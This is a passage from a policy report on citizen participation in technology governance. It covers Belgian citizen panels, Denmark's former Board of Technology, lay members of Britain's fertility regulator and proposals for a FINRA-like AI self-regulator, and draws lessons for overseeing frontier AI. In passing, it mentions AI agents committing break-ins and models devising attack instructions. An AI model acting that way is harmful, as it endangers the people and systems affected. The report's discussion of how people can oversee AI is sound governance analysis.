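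Brussels has a permanent climate assembly with new members for each cycle. According to *Belgium*, by the public participation consultancy Missions Publiques, 65 to 100 people are chosen by lottery each time and deliberate for five days over several months. The first group met from February to April 2023 to discuss how to live in the city under the climate of 2050, and gave the government its recommendations on housing that June. In May 2024, the ministers for the environment and for mobility reported back in person. About 30 of the group's roughly 100 members attended, according to Missions Publiques' *Citizens' Climate Assembly of Brussels, 1st Cycle Report*.

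The assembly's main weakness is legal. Velghe and colleagues note that the decree protects the Ostbelgien model beyond the next elections by making its panels mandatory, and that processes in Brussels and Wallonia do not necessarily have this protection. Of the three bodies, only Ostbelgien's is known to have had a panel at work in autumn 2026.

In December 2019, the Brussels parliament approved a separate scheme for committees of 15 of its members and 45 citizens. CAST cites studies in which politicians who took part in assemblies viewed them more favourably. Sitting together may therefore help citizens win allies, although experienced politicians could also dominate the discussion.

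### What would carry over to AI

The division between a council and separate panels is most worth copying. Council members have already learned to question witnesses while serving on a panel, and each panel dissolves before companies or campaign groups have much time to win over its members. An AI council could spend its 18 months learning about risk thresholds and test environments, then ask 50 newcomers one narrow question they could answer without knowing how the model was trained, such as how soon a company must disclose a break-in by its AI agent.

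The Ostbelgien timetable is far too slow for overseeing AI, however. The Council chose the sixth panel's subject, teaching emotional skills in schools, in March 2024. According to *Ausschuss IV* of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community, the recommendations arrived in November 2024, the third hearing took place in February 2026, and the plenary closed the matter on 30 March 2026. An AI body that finished a two-year process in September 2026, when six companies signed the White House Accord, would have chosen its subject before Trump's second term began. In Ostbelgien, the annual calendar and the year allowed for implementation take up most of the time. The committee normally replies only four to six weeks after the first hearing. An AI body could keep that deadline for replies and let its council convene a panel whenever it saw the need. It would also need a bigger secretariat, because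 several panels a year proved too many for a region of 77,000 people.

The duty to reply with reasons would be easy to copy. A study for Luxembourg's parliament, the Chambre des Députés (2026), suggests building reasoned replies and citizen follow-up committees into any permanent assembly from the start. But Ostbelgien's government can usually do what a panel asks, because it funds care and makes rules for schools. A regulator that agreed with a panel on AI testing would still have to make companies comply, and it could not force them to in the United States, where testing is voluntary.

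Reasons for rejecting a recommendation are also less useful when the evidence is secret. Ostbelgien's panels hear the parliament's answers in open session. An AI regulator could reject a recommendation because of test results that a company had redacted, as Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, and the panel could not tell whether the rejection was sound. To address this, a few council members could undergo security vetting, read the full material and tell the others whether it supports the decision. But those members would be obvious targets for lobbying, and their colleagues would have to take their word.

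The care panel could make up for missing witnesses because its members knew about care. Hardly anyone drawn by lottery has seen an unreleased AI model, so whoever picks the witnesses would have even more influence over an AI panel. The Ostbelgien rule that citizens make this choice is therefore worth keeping. The power to exclude people for personal interest is also worth keeping, but "personal interest" would need a clearer definition. For example, an OpenAI employee should not sit on a panel about OpenAI, but a nurse whose pension fund owns Nvidia shares probably should be allowed to.

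Political goodwill would be the hardest thing to reproduce. Niessen and Reuchamps list twelve factors behind the unanimous vote of 2019, including part-time politicians in close contact with residents and an election three months away, when opposing citizen participation looked risky. Public demand was not among them, since politicians and experts had designed the model. The panels also did not threaten a powerful industry. A relatives' council costs a care home very little, whereas a three-month delay to a new AI model could cost its developer a great deal. If even a friendly parliament wanted some of the agenda back after five years, an AI council would need a firm legal right to choose subjects that its sponsors would prefer to avoid.

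Joint drafting on the Paris model would also be riskier for frontier AI. In Paris, the civil servants who told members what was feasible worked for the city, which answers to voters. The people who best know whether an AI safeguard is feasible mostly work for the companies that would have to pay for it, so a panel would need its own engineers before negotiating the text.

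## The Danish Board of Technology and permanent offices for citizen panels

A permanent public office can also organize public participation without a standing group of citizens. Its staff can convene a new lay panel for each technology and dissolve the panel once it has reported. Denmark had such an office, the Danish Board of Technology, from 1986 to 2012. It became internationally known for participatory technology assessment, in which members of the public help judge a technology's consequences. A board drawn mostly from unions, employers, local government and research chose the subjects, whereas in Ostbelgien citizens choose them.

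### From a temporary board to a permanent one

The idea came from the Social Liberals, a small centre party. In 1981 four of its members of parliament proposed an independent "technology academy" with 17 members elected by parliament (Dybkjær, Baunsgaard and colleagues, 1981, *Forslag til Lov om et teknologiakademi*). Lone Dybkjær led a second attempt in 1985, this time for a technology board. The Danish parliament passed her bill on 31 May by 72 votes to 63, with the parties of the centre-right government voting against it (Folketinget, 1985).

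Some accounts date the Board to 1985 and others to 1986, because the founding Act dates from 6 June 1985 but the members' terms began on 1 January 1986, according to a later amending bill, Undervisningsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om et teknologinævn* (1988). A parliamentary committee named four of the 15 members, the research councils named three, and unions, employers, consumers, adult educators, local authorities and others named the rest. The law was temporary, and parliament was supposed to review it in 1988–89. The education ministry asked for another year, partly because late appointments had left too little experience to judge, and more postponements followed.

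Some old opponents of the Board had softened by the time Folketinget (1995) debated a permanent replacement on 19 January. Kim Behnke's Progress Party had voted against the Board and later tried to abolish it, but he praised the way it explained difficult technology to the public. Most of the argument was about whom the new board should answer to. The old one dealt with parliament through a nine-member committee, which several speakers thought had worked badly. The government wanted to drop the committee and make the Board a self-governing institution.

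Kjeld Rahbæk Møller of the Socialist People's Party objected that the Board was influential because it belonged to parliament and people therefore saw it as neutral towards the ministries. Bruno Jerup of the Red-Green Alliance liked the idea of independence but thought the bill gave the minister too much control. He also wanted to bar the Board from accepting gifts, since donors might influence it or appear to. Møller's party eventually voted for the bill in order to preserve broad support, according to the committee report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om Teknologirådet* (1995).

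The new Act passed on 14 June 1995 and took effect on 1 August. It set up three parts:

- a governing board of 11, which chose the subjects;
- a board of up to 50 representatives from organisations, which met twice a year to discuss projects and suggest new ones;
- a permanent secretariat.

The minister chose the chair and three other members of the governing board, and organisations nominated the other seven, so Jerup exaggerated in calling it a ministerial committee. Members of parliament could not sit on it. Under the Act, the Board had to favour methods that directly involved individual members of the public. The Board had to report to parliament every year, but parliament had no duty to respond. The Board's grant depended on the annual Finance Act.

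### How a consensus conference works

The Board's best-known method was the consensus conference, in which a small lay panel questions experts and writes a joint report on a technology. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, gives the size of the panel as 14 to 16 people, while Perko (2025) gives 12 to 16. The standard procedure has seven steps:

1. **Recruitment.** The office selects a panel with a mix of social and demographic backgrounds.
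2. **Planning.** Six to eight experts in different aspects of the subject form a planning committee, which is responsible for balance. It approves an introductory text, often by a science journalist.
3. **Preparation.** The panel meets for two weekends, drafts its questions and picks the experts it wants to hear from the committee's suggestions.
4. **Public hearing.** The experts answer the questions in front of an audience.
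5. **Drafting.** The panel withdraws to write its report, often working late into the night. It looks for conclusions that everyone can accept and does not settle them by majority vote.
6. **Corrections.** The panel presents the report on the last day. Experts may point out errors of fact, but they may not change the panel's opinions.
7. **Delivery.** The office sends the report to parliament and to others with a stake in the subject.

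Each member gives up about eight days, including a four-day conference. This modest demand makes the format easier to repeat than a long assembly. A panel this small, about the size of the UK People's Panel on AI, can test which arguments hold up under questioning by people with no professional stake in them, but it cannot measure public opinion.

Whoever proposes the experts has a good deal of power over that questioning. Behnke complained in 1995, without giving figures, that the Board often failed to invite opponents, so everyone knew in advance how a conference would end. Møller, who also gave no figures, replied that the conferences he had attended included people with very different views, and that members of parliament had often been free to join in the preparations but had rarely done so.

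Blok's study of a May 2003 conference on environmental economics supports Møller, at least for that event. The topics included putting a price on nature to weigh costs against benefits. Blok attended the conference, analysed its documents and interviewed the project's coordinator. He found that economists had to defend their methods against other experts who rejected them, and did not persuade the panel. In his view, they failed partly because they had not thought about the values built into their work. He suggests that such events are also "expert dissent conferences", since they bring professional disagreements into the open.

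The panel's discussions were closed, and no record of them exists. Outsiders could read what the members agreed on, but not who had given way or why. Panels also depend on experts for facts they have little time to check. At a conference on gene therapy in September 1995, experts told the panel that patents could not cover medical treatments. A panel that accepts such a statement has little reason to recommend anything about patents, even if the statement is incomplete.

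### What parliament did with the reports

The usual example of success is a 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterwards, while the technology was still young, parliament decided not to fund gene technology on animals under a national research programme. The conference may not have caused this decision, because Danish politicians were already wary of gene technology and had passed one of the world's first laws on it in 1986.

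Møller's second example in the 1995 debate was a well-known hearing on mapping the human genome, which he said had led to legislation. He also cited European surveys in which Danes were among the most critical of technology but also the best informed, and unusually trusting of the authorities. He gave the Board much of the credit for this. Danish schools, newspapers and adult education could also explain the pattern, and comparing countries is not enough to distinguish their effects from the Board's.

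*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) examined the conferences' effects on parliament and public debate. Drawing on this work, Blok writes that the Board's strong links with parliament made panels more likely to affect policy. The format did much worse without such links. David Guston evaluated the first American consensus conference, on telecommunications in 1997, and found hardly any effect on policy.

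The Board made larger claims when it was fighting for survival. In Teknologirådet's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag*, dated January 2011 but evidently written a year later, it said that its reports had saved large sums on public computer systems and that its work on chemicals had led to the EU's REACH rules. It gave no figures for the savings, and REACH had many other sponsors. Much of this work was expert analysis, so it is weak evidence about the influence of lay panels.

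Demand from parliament was also falling. The Danish entry in the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a 2013 survey by EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices, reports a marked drop in requests for parliamentary hearings over the previous five years. It attributes the drop to the hardening division between left and right, which had left politicians less interested in independent assessments. The entry appears to be the Board's own account, but the Board was trying to win back parliament's support and is unlikely to have invented a decline in its usefulness.

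### How the Board lost its grant

On 15 November 2011, the eight parties to Denmark's research deal agreed to add 300 million kroner to the national research reserve, partly by cancelling the Board's grant. According to the bill that followed, Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the grant had been 10.5 million kroner in 2011, or about €1.4 million. It covered only 3.5% of the increase. The governing coalition consisted of three of the four parties that had voted to create the Board in 1985.

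At first the Board's staff did not know whether they were losing only the grant or the whole institution. In their formal reply, they argued that the deal concerned only the money, so parliament could keep the Act and find another grant for 2013. They also asked for an international evaluation, as they had in 2010 and 2011. EPTA (2011) sent the members of parliament an open letter of protest, and *Nature* criticised the decision in an editorial.

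The research minister, Morten Østergaard, wrote in *Svar på L 79* (2012) that the cut was a matter of priorities and implied no criticism of the Board's work. In *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the Folketing committee handling the bill praised the Board's independence and fresh thinking but recommended abolishing it, with no changes to the bill. Parliament abolished the Board without first evaluating it. The *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012) received royal assent on 18 June and took effect on 20 June.

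A non-profit foundation took over the Board's work, and the state helped to set it up with 0.3 million kroner, according to Folketinget's *Aktstykke nr. 65*. The foundation had to compete for projects on ordinary market terms. Parliament agreed a temporary framework for cooperation in 2012 and 2013, and named two of its members to the foundation's board of representatives. The foundation merged with DeltagerDanmark, another participation organisation, in 2023 and became Democracy X in 2024. EPTA now lists it as an associate member.

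Most of the staff's expertise survived, but they lost the freedom to choose their subjects. Under the 1995 Act, the Board could spend its grant on a question that no ministry or company wanted to raise. The foundation has to find a funder for each project. It adopted rules to limit funders' influence on the work, which can protect a project's findings but cannot help the foundation study a question that no one will fund.

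### Offices in other countries

Norway copied the Danish design in 1999. Its government appoints 15 members for four-year terms, mostly from universities and business. Members of parliament cannot join because, according to EPTA, "one should not give advice to oneself".

The Dutch and Swiss offices belong to scientific academies. The Netherlands founded what is now the Rathenau Institute in 1986. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences houses it, and the education ministry funds it. TA-SWISS began in 1992 and later joined the Swiss Academies of Arts and Sciences. Both have held lay panels, which the Swiss called PubliForums, but expert studies make up more of their work. An academy gives an office some distance from day-to-day politics, but it also means that an office meant to question research belongs to researchers.

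The United States had the oldest of these offices. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it independent advice on science and technology. Twelve members of Congress, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. The OTA consulted panels of experts and interested groups, but not lay panels of the Danish kind. After the Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, Congress stopped funding the OTA, and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the founding Act, so the office still exists in law but has no staff or funding.

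### The successor's work on AI

In September 2023, the Board's successor asked to address the Danish parliament's digitalisation committee about society's role in technology, using generative AI as its example. The slides, Teknologirådet-DeltagerDanmark's *Tag styringen på teknologiudvikling ved at inddrage samfundet*, argued that transparency is not enough to earn trust and that the public should take part. They proposed involving the public when governments write strategies, guidelines and laws or plan large computer systems.

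A member of the Socialist People's Party (SF) then asked whether Denmark could use the organisation's experience from TITAN, a project in which it had involved citizens. That May, the party had included a citizens' assembly and an independent AI supervisor in its plan for AI (SF, 2023). In *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF)*, the digital minister, Bjerre (2023), agreed that involving citizens was highly relevant. She wrote that her ministry already worked this way, and gave the example of a council of experts from business and the public sector. She did not commit to funding a panel.

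Denmark had no publicly funded office with a duty to consult citizens when ChatGPT was released, although it had helped to invent the practice. A private foundation, TrygFonden, initiated a public hearing on AI instead and published a report on it, *Afrapportering på folkehøring*, in February 2024. The old Board could have organised such a hearing on its own initiative, as it did for other new technologies.

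### Lessons for an AI panel office

A law that only establishes an AI panel office would protect it poorly. The OTA lost its staff even though its statute remained in force, and in Denmark the parties agreed to remove the money seven months before the repeal. Making another institution depend on the panels would protect the office better. For example, a law could bar an AI regulator from changing a risk threshold until a citizen panel had reported and the regulator had replied in public. Closing the office would then delay the regulator's work, so its officials would have a reason to defend the office's budget. Such a rule should cover only a few important decisions, because convening a panel before every new model would delay releases and exhaust the staff.

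These cases don't show how close the office should be to parliament. Denmark loosened the Board's ties to parliament in 1995, and sixteen years later no party defended its grant. But the OTA, which members of Congress oversaw directly, closed within weeks of the new Danish Act taking effect. Møller was probably right that a parliamentary body can more easily get politicians to listen, but this helps only while politicians of more than one party want the advice. An AI office should treat a fall in requests from either side as an early warning, and ask for an outside evaluation before anyone proposes to close it.

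Having several funders would not automatically solve the problem of relying on one, either. The Board signed EU contracts worth 13 million kroner in 2011, more than its whole grant, but it could not spend that money on subjects of its own choosing. An AI office funded by commissions would probably find plenty of clients. AI companies might happily pay for a panel on chatbots in schools, but they would be less keen to pay for one on whether they should stop training a model. Jerup's proposed ban on gifts looks sensible, provided public money covers at least the staff and a few panels a year.

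The conference procedure would suit AI fairly well. Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced models are, and a public hearing would make them defend their assumptions to people outside the field. But a planning committee of six to eight experts would probably include people with ties to AI companies or to groups campaigning against them. This is another reason to let citizens choose the witnesses, as Ostbelgien does.

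The corrections stage would also need to change. Facts and judgments are often hard to separate in a report on AI. If a panel wrote that a model had passed its safety tests only because the tests were too easy, the developer's expert might call this a factual error, while an outside evaluator might call it the main finding. The office could publish every requested correction, with the name and employer of whoever requested it, and let the panel decide whether to accept it.

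## Lay members on regulators and AI safety institutes

Lay members of a regulator serve for years alongside professionals, usually with an equal vote, whereas the Danish panels questioned experts for a few days. Britain's fertility regulator gives lay members most of its seats.

### A regulator with a lay majority

Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) in 1990, twelve years after the first IVF baby was born. It licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. In its early years, its position was a little like an AI regulator's today. The technology was changing fast, people disagreed deeply about the moral questions, and a small profession understood the science far better than anyone else.

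The rules on membership are in *Schedule 1 The Authority*, part of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. The health secretary appoints all the members. Three groups count as professionals:

- doctors;
- people who keep or use eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body;
- people who commission or fund research of that kind.

Nobody who has ever belonged to one of these groups can be the chair or deputy chair. Professionals must hold at least a third of the other seats but fewer than half. On a board of 14, that means four or five of the 12 ordinary seats, which leaves lay members with nine or ten votes, enough to win any vote if they agree. HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 11 March 2026* (2026) lists nine lay and four professional members as present.

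Absences could still leave lay members outnumbered. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) set the quorum at a third of the members, so five people could meet for a board of 14, and three of them might be professionals. The chair, who is always a lay member, may then refuse to hold a vote but does not have to.

### From a new technique to a single patient

Mitochondrial donation illustrates how lay members share in decisions at different stages. The technique helps women who are likely to pass on a serious mitochondrial disease. It moves the nuclear DNA from the woman's egg or embryo into a donor's, which has healthy mitochondria. HFEA describes the route to treatment:

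1. **Science.** An expert panel reviewed the technique's safety and effectiveness in four reports over five years.
2. **Law.** Parliament passed regulations permitting it in February 2015.
3. **Policy.** The full Authority approved cautious use in December 2016, two weeks after the panel's last report, for patients to whom the alternatives offered little or nothing.
4. **Clinic.** The Licence Committee checks the staff, equipment and experience of any clinic that wants to offer it.
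5. **Patient.** The Statutory Approvals Committee considers each patient separately.

At the last stage, the committee works through the fixed questions in its decision trees, such as whether the clinic's licence expressly covers the method. If an answer is unsatisfactory, it can refuse with reasons or adjourn for more information (HFEA, 2025). By July 2025 the committee had approved 35 patients, and eight babies had been born (HFEA, 2025). The experts judged the science, elected politicians decided whether to allow the technique, and a board with a lay majority decided when to begin.

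| Body | Who votes | What it decides | If the vote is tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Authority | All members present | Policy and the code of practice | The chair decides |
| Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee | Three to six Authority members | Which laboratory processes clinics may use | The committee's chair decides |
| Licence Committee | Up to seven members | Complex or controversial licences | The application fails |
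| Statutory Approvals Committee | Up to five Authority members per meeting | Individual mitochondrial treatments, and new conditions for embryo testing | The committee's chair decides |

The scientific committee can have up to eleven outside experts, but they cannot vote. In February 2026, for example, its voting members agreed to amend the list of authorised processes, according to the minutes (HFEA, 2026). The Licence Committee also hears advisers without giving them a vote, so lay members can overrule them. If the committee rejects their advice, it must record why and send a copy to the clinic or other party concerned.

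The board's committees do not necessarily have a lay majority. In May 2025, five members considered an application to test embryos for a rare inherited condition, according to minutes from HFEA's *Statutory Approvals Committee* (2025). The biographies in HFEA's *Meet our Authority members* show that three of the five were doctors: a clinical geneticist, who chaired the meeting, and two fertility specialists. The others were a retired bishop and a patient advocate who had worked for a fertility clinic, so doctors had the majority that the Act denies them on the full board. Medical knowledge is useful for such decisions, but so is a lay view of which conditions are serious enough to justify testing. Routine licensing goes to a panel of HFEA staff, which has no lay members.

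### Who the lay members are

The lay members of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) are not very representative of the public. The chair, Julia Chain, once ran a leading law firm. Another lay member is a professor of medical law who has studied assisted reproduction for twenty years. The HFEA says its lay members bring knowledge of fields such as law, religion, finance and journalism, as well as personal experience of fertility treatment.

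This is partly a result of how the government recruits them. In *Members of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)*, an applicant pack, the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) asked both lay and professional candidates for a strong record "at a senior level". The post pays £7,883 a year for three days a month, or about £219 a day. Ministers decide whether to reappoint a member after a term of up to three years, and members normally serve no more than two terms or ten years in total.

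A care worker without a senior career would fail the first criterion, however good her judgment. People drawn by lottery don't have to meet it, and a large enough group of them can resemble the population. Appointed lay members can claim only that they are competent and come from outside the profession. They will probably cope better with a long technical file, but they owe their seats to a minister, who can choose people likely to agree with the government. An AI regulator that filled its lay seats with retired judges and university professors would gain some independence from the industry but little claim to speak for the public.

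### Other ways to include outsiders

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on treatments, used separate bodies for questions of value and for individual decisions. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 people, chosen from volunteers to reflect the population, and replaced a third of them each year. The Council considered questions such as whether a patient's age should affect priority for treatment. Other committees, which included a few lay members of their own, decided which drugs were worth the money.

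Council members could discuss what is fair without understanding a drug trial. NICE could decline their advice, however. In 2006 most members supported a "rule of rescue", under which the health service would sometimes spend more than usual to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE did not adopt the rule, arguing that it also had to consider anonymous patients who had nobody to plead for them. That argument is reasonable, and the Council could not force a compromise. NICE later replaced the Council with NICE Listens, a programme that recruits a new group for each subject.

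In the United States, federal rules require outsiders on the boards that review research on human subjects. A board must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no connection to the institution. The same person can fill both roles. A full meeting cannot approve a study unless a non-scientist is present, but there may be only one, whom the other members can easily outvote.

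The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, which fund it. Public governors outnumber industry governors on its board and cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or dealer. Like the HFEA's lay members, they tend to be accomplished people, such as former regulators, executives and academics.

FINRA also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Cato Institute recounts that Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, after gaps in self-regulation had become apparent. More of the industry's rules and disciplinary decisions then needed federal approval or became open to federal review. This makes it hard to know how much of FINRA's record to credit to its public governors, because any board that expects the SEC to reject a weak rule has good reason to write a stronger one.

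### Whether lay members change decisions

Some of the clearest figures on lay members' influence come from courts. In German criminal trials, lay judges vote alongside professional ones, and in the lower courts two lay judges often sit with a single professional. In *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts* (1972), Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel estimated from professional judges' reports on several hundred trials that lay judges changed the verdict in fewer than 2% of cases and the sentence in about 6%.

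The lay judges weren't necessarily just deferring. Most trials were probably clear enough for everyone to agree, and a professional who has to persuade two laypeople may prepare a more careful argument. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a lay majority would produce very different decisions. Lay judges affected sentences more often than verdicts, which may also be relevant because how severely to punish someone is more openly a question of values.

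Lay members also tend to talk less. *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards* (2012), an observational study by Charles Lidz and colleagues of research ethics boards at American medical centres, found that community members took a smaller part in discussions than other members did. Being outnumbered may be part of the reason. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), by Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker, reports an experiment with 94 five-person groups. When women were a minority and the group decided by majority vote, they spoke for much less than their share of the time, but requiring unanimity largely closed the gap. Gender is not the same as lay status, but a lone outsider on a technical board is in a similar position, and colleagues who need her vote have more reason to listen to her.

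Lay members may also come to think like insiders. Christine Hogg and Charlotte Williamson argue in *Whose Interests Do Lay People Represent?* (2001) that some lay members of health committees support professional interests instead of challenging them. Their article proposes a way to classify lay members but does not measure how often this happens. A shift toward insiders' views is also hard to tell apart from learning. A member who worried about a technique in her first year and accepts it in her fifth may have grown too close to the profession, or may have seen good evidence that the technique is safe.

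Outsiders cannot easily check whether the HFEA's lay and professional members vote differently. Its ordinary meetings are open to the public, but it usually aims for consensus, and the minutes do not normally record how each member voted. Nobody is known to have compared the two groups' votes.

### Proposals for a supervised AI self-regulator

FINRA has become the favourite model for American AI policy. An April 2026 Lawfare article proposed that AI companies govern themselves through binding rules that the government could approve or change. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces the idea from that article to Google, which adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis published a similar plan on 14 July (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). Later that month, Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering such a body under the SEC, the only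 federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them.

Austin argues that FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. SAFA, the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would lack that supervision. According to 李, the government's version of the authority stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, would allow self-regulators a narrow role at most.

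These arguments mainly concern government supervision. Nobody is known to have published a detailed plan for giving lay members votes at SAFA or an AI safety institute. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle* summarises a review of 80 participatory AI projects, which found that the vast majority consulted particular communities on narrow details and gave them no real power to decide. A design for lay seats therefore has to borrow from other fields.

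### Where lay seats would matter

A lay member's influence depends on what the board has the power to decide. The HFEA can refuse a licence, whereas AI safety institutes mostly test models and give advice. Lay members of an institute could help decide which dangers it studies first and how much it publishes, but they could not stop a company from acting. Institutes can also be close to ministers. When the British government named a new vice-chair of its AI Security Institute in September 2026, it also made her security adviser to its AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A regulator with legal powers, like the one Australia plans, would be a better place for lay votes.

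SAFA would decide more than an institute does, at least for its members. According to 李, it would set the criteria for which models need evaluation. Its membership rules were still unsettled in late September. Its first evaluations were not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models, some of whom fear that its standards could become a barrier to entry. Lay members would therefore have to watch for standards that are too weak and for standards that mainly inconvenience the founders' competitors.

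Outsiders could also sit on the independent board safety committee that the White House Accord asks each company to have. But directors have legal duties to the company, and an outsider who voted for a costly delay would have to justify it as consistent with those duties. This is easier at Anthropic and OpenAI, which are public benefit corporations, because their directors may weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'. A company could also give outsiders a seat on an advisory committee, where they would be freer to speak but would have no board vote.

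### Seats and votes

Suppose a 12-member board needs seven votes to pass a proposal. Each expert independently has an 80% chance of supporting it, and the lay members all vote the same way. The table shows the chance that the lay members' votes determine the result.

| Lay seats | Expert seats | Chance that the lay votes decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 4% |
| 3 | 9 | 26% |
| 5 | 7 | 79% |
| 7 | 5 | 100% |

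These figures overstate the influence of the smaller groups of lay members. Experts read the same evidence and often have similar training, so they will agree more often than independent voters would. If the experts always voted together, five lay members could never change a result, while seven always could. Lay members will also disagree among themselves. One or two lay members may still be useful for asking awkward questions, but a sponsor should not describe their presence as public control.

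SAFA's founders are unlikely to accept a lay majority at first. A compromise would require separate majorities of lay and expert members for a few decisions, such as weakening a testing standard or exempting a model from evaluation. Either group could then block a change and keep the existing standard in force. Similarly, a tied vote on the HFEA's Licence Committee leaves a clinic without its licence. Experts would keep control of technical details, on which lay members have little to add.

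The definition of "lay" needs as much care as the number of seats. The HFEA's rule covers current and former professionals, as well as funders. An AI version would bar anyone who had ever worked for or financed a frontier developer from being chair. This would probably affect some of 李's candidates for SAFA's posts. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He could still hold a professional seat or advise without a vote, but he could not be chair. The rule should also cover people who work for campaigns against AI development, since they too have a professional stake in the outcome.

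Sponsors could fill some lay seats by lottery instead of appointment. This would bring in people whom a recruitment panel looking for senior executives would miss, although three or four people cannot represent a country. The lottery could draw from former members of citizens' panels on AI, who would already have some preparation. Ostbelgien selects its council from former panel members in this way. Lay members would need proper pay and a legal right to time off work, because three days a month for three years is hard to fit around a shift job.

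### Test results, clearance and dissent

Lay members can judge a safety decision only if they see the evidence behind it. The HFEA's Licence Committee normally receives its papers a week before it meets. They include the inspector's recommendation and about three years of the clinic's licensing history, and the clinic has usually had a chance to comment on the inspector's material. For an AI developer, the equivalent papers would be the full evaluation report, a record of past incidents and the company's reply. A similar schedule could just fit within the voluntary American framework's 30-day window before release. If lay members got the papers a week before the decision, evaluators would have roughly three weeks to test the model and write up the results.

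Some of this evidence would be dangerous to publish, such as instructions for an attack that a model had devised. Lay members who see it would need security clearance, which gives the government a way to influence who sits on the board. A vetting office could reject a troublesome candidate without explaining why, and residence requirements could exclude recent immigrants. To limit this, the board could seek clearance for only two or three members, at least one of them lay, and have them vouch for a summary for the others. Someone who failed vetting could then keep their seat and vote. An independent judge could hear appeals against refused clearances.

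Cleared members also need a way to disagree in public. An HFEA member can ask to have their vote recorded, but the minutes do not usually attribute comments to anyone, and private deliberations stay confidential. That may encourage frank discussion about patients. On AI, it could make a lay member appear to have endorsed a decision she had opposed because of confidential evidence. She should have the right to publish a short dissent alongside the decision. Officials could remove details that would help an attacker, but they could not remove her conclusion or hide the fact that they had cut something. METR obtained roughly these terms for its assessment of Anthropic, so companies would struggle to argue that they are unworkable.

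## Powers: advice, agenda-setting, binding decisions and vetoes

Lay members of a regulator share the powers it already has. A separate citizen body usually gets its powers from the government or company it is meant to oversee, and most such bodies get very little power. The table lists six powers a sponsor could grant.

| Power | What usually creates it | If the authority ignores the body | A real case |
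|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A minister's letter, or a contract with the organisers | Nothing, apart from bad publicity | The Belgian foreign ministry's AI panel |
| Advice with a duty to reply | A statute, decree or parliamentary resolution | It breaks a procedural rule, but it can still reject the advice once it has replied | Ostbelgien's citizens' panels |
| Choice of topics | The body's founding decree or charter | The body can still publish its findings, perhaps without official evidence | The Paris Citizens' Assembly |
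| Putting a question to voters or a legislature | A law or pledge made before the body meets | No vote takes place, unless a law guarantees one | British Columbia's assembly on voting reform |
| Binding decisions in a delegated field | A statute or a company charter | It acts unlawfully, or breaks its own charter | Meta's Oversight Board |
| Veto | A constitution or statute that makes the body's consent a condition | Its action is invalid, and a court can stop it | American federal grand juries |

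These powers are listed only roughly in order of strength, because a body with binding powers may never decide anything important if its sponsor picks every question.

When a citizen assembly's proposal goes to a referendum, the outcome can depend on the threshold for passing it, as it did in British Columbia. In 2004 the Canadian province asked an assembly of 160 residents, nearly all chosen by lottery, whether it should change its voting system. The government had promised to put any proposed change to a referendum, and it did so in May 2005, using a question the assembly had written. Almost 58% of voters supported the proposal, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed.

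Officials and companies can agree to be bound by another body's decisions without a statute. Before a 2016 assembly on flooding, the mayor of Gdańsk in Poland promised to carry out any recommendation that at least 80% of the members supported. He had the power to carry out the measures himself, but a later mayor could have dropped the policy. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bound itself by charter to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board's opinions on Meta's general policies are only advice, so the company kept control over the decisions where a defeat would harm it most.

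A federal grand jury is the closest thing to a citizen veto in regular use. Its 16 to 23 members are chosen by lottery and can serve for 18 months or longer. The US Constitution normally prevents federal prosecutors from trying anyone for a serious crime unless a grand jury has approved the charge, and at least 12 members must agree. Grand juries rarely refuse. In 2010 prosecutors pursued about 162,000 federal cases, and grand juries turned down 11. Most of those cases were probably sound, but the prosecutor also chooses the evidence, and no defence lawyer is in the room to dispute it.

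A refusal does not always end the matter. In August 2025 a grand jury in Washington declined to indict a man who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer. Prosecutors instead charged him with a misdemeanour, which needs no grand jury, and a trial jury later acquitted him. A company whose AI model was refused approval might similarly present it as a minor update to an approved model.

### Three ways to measure participation

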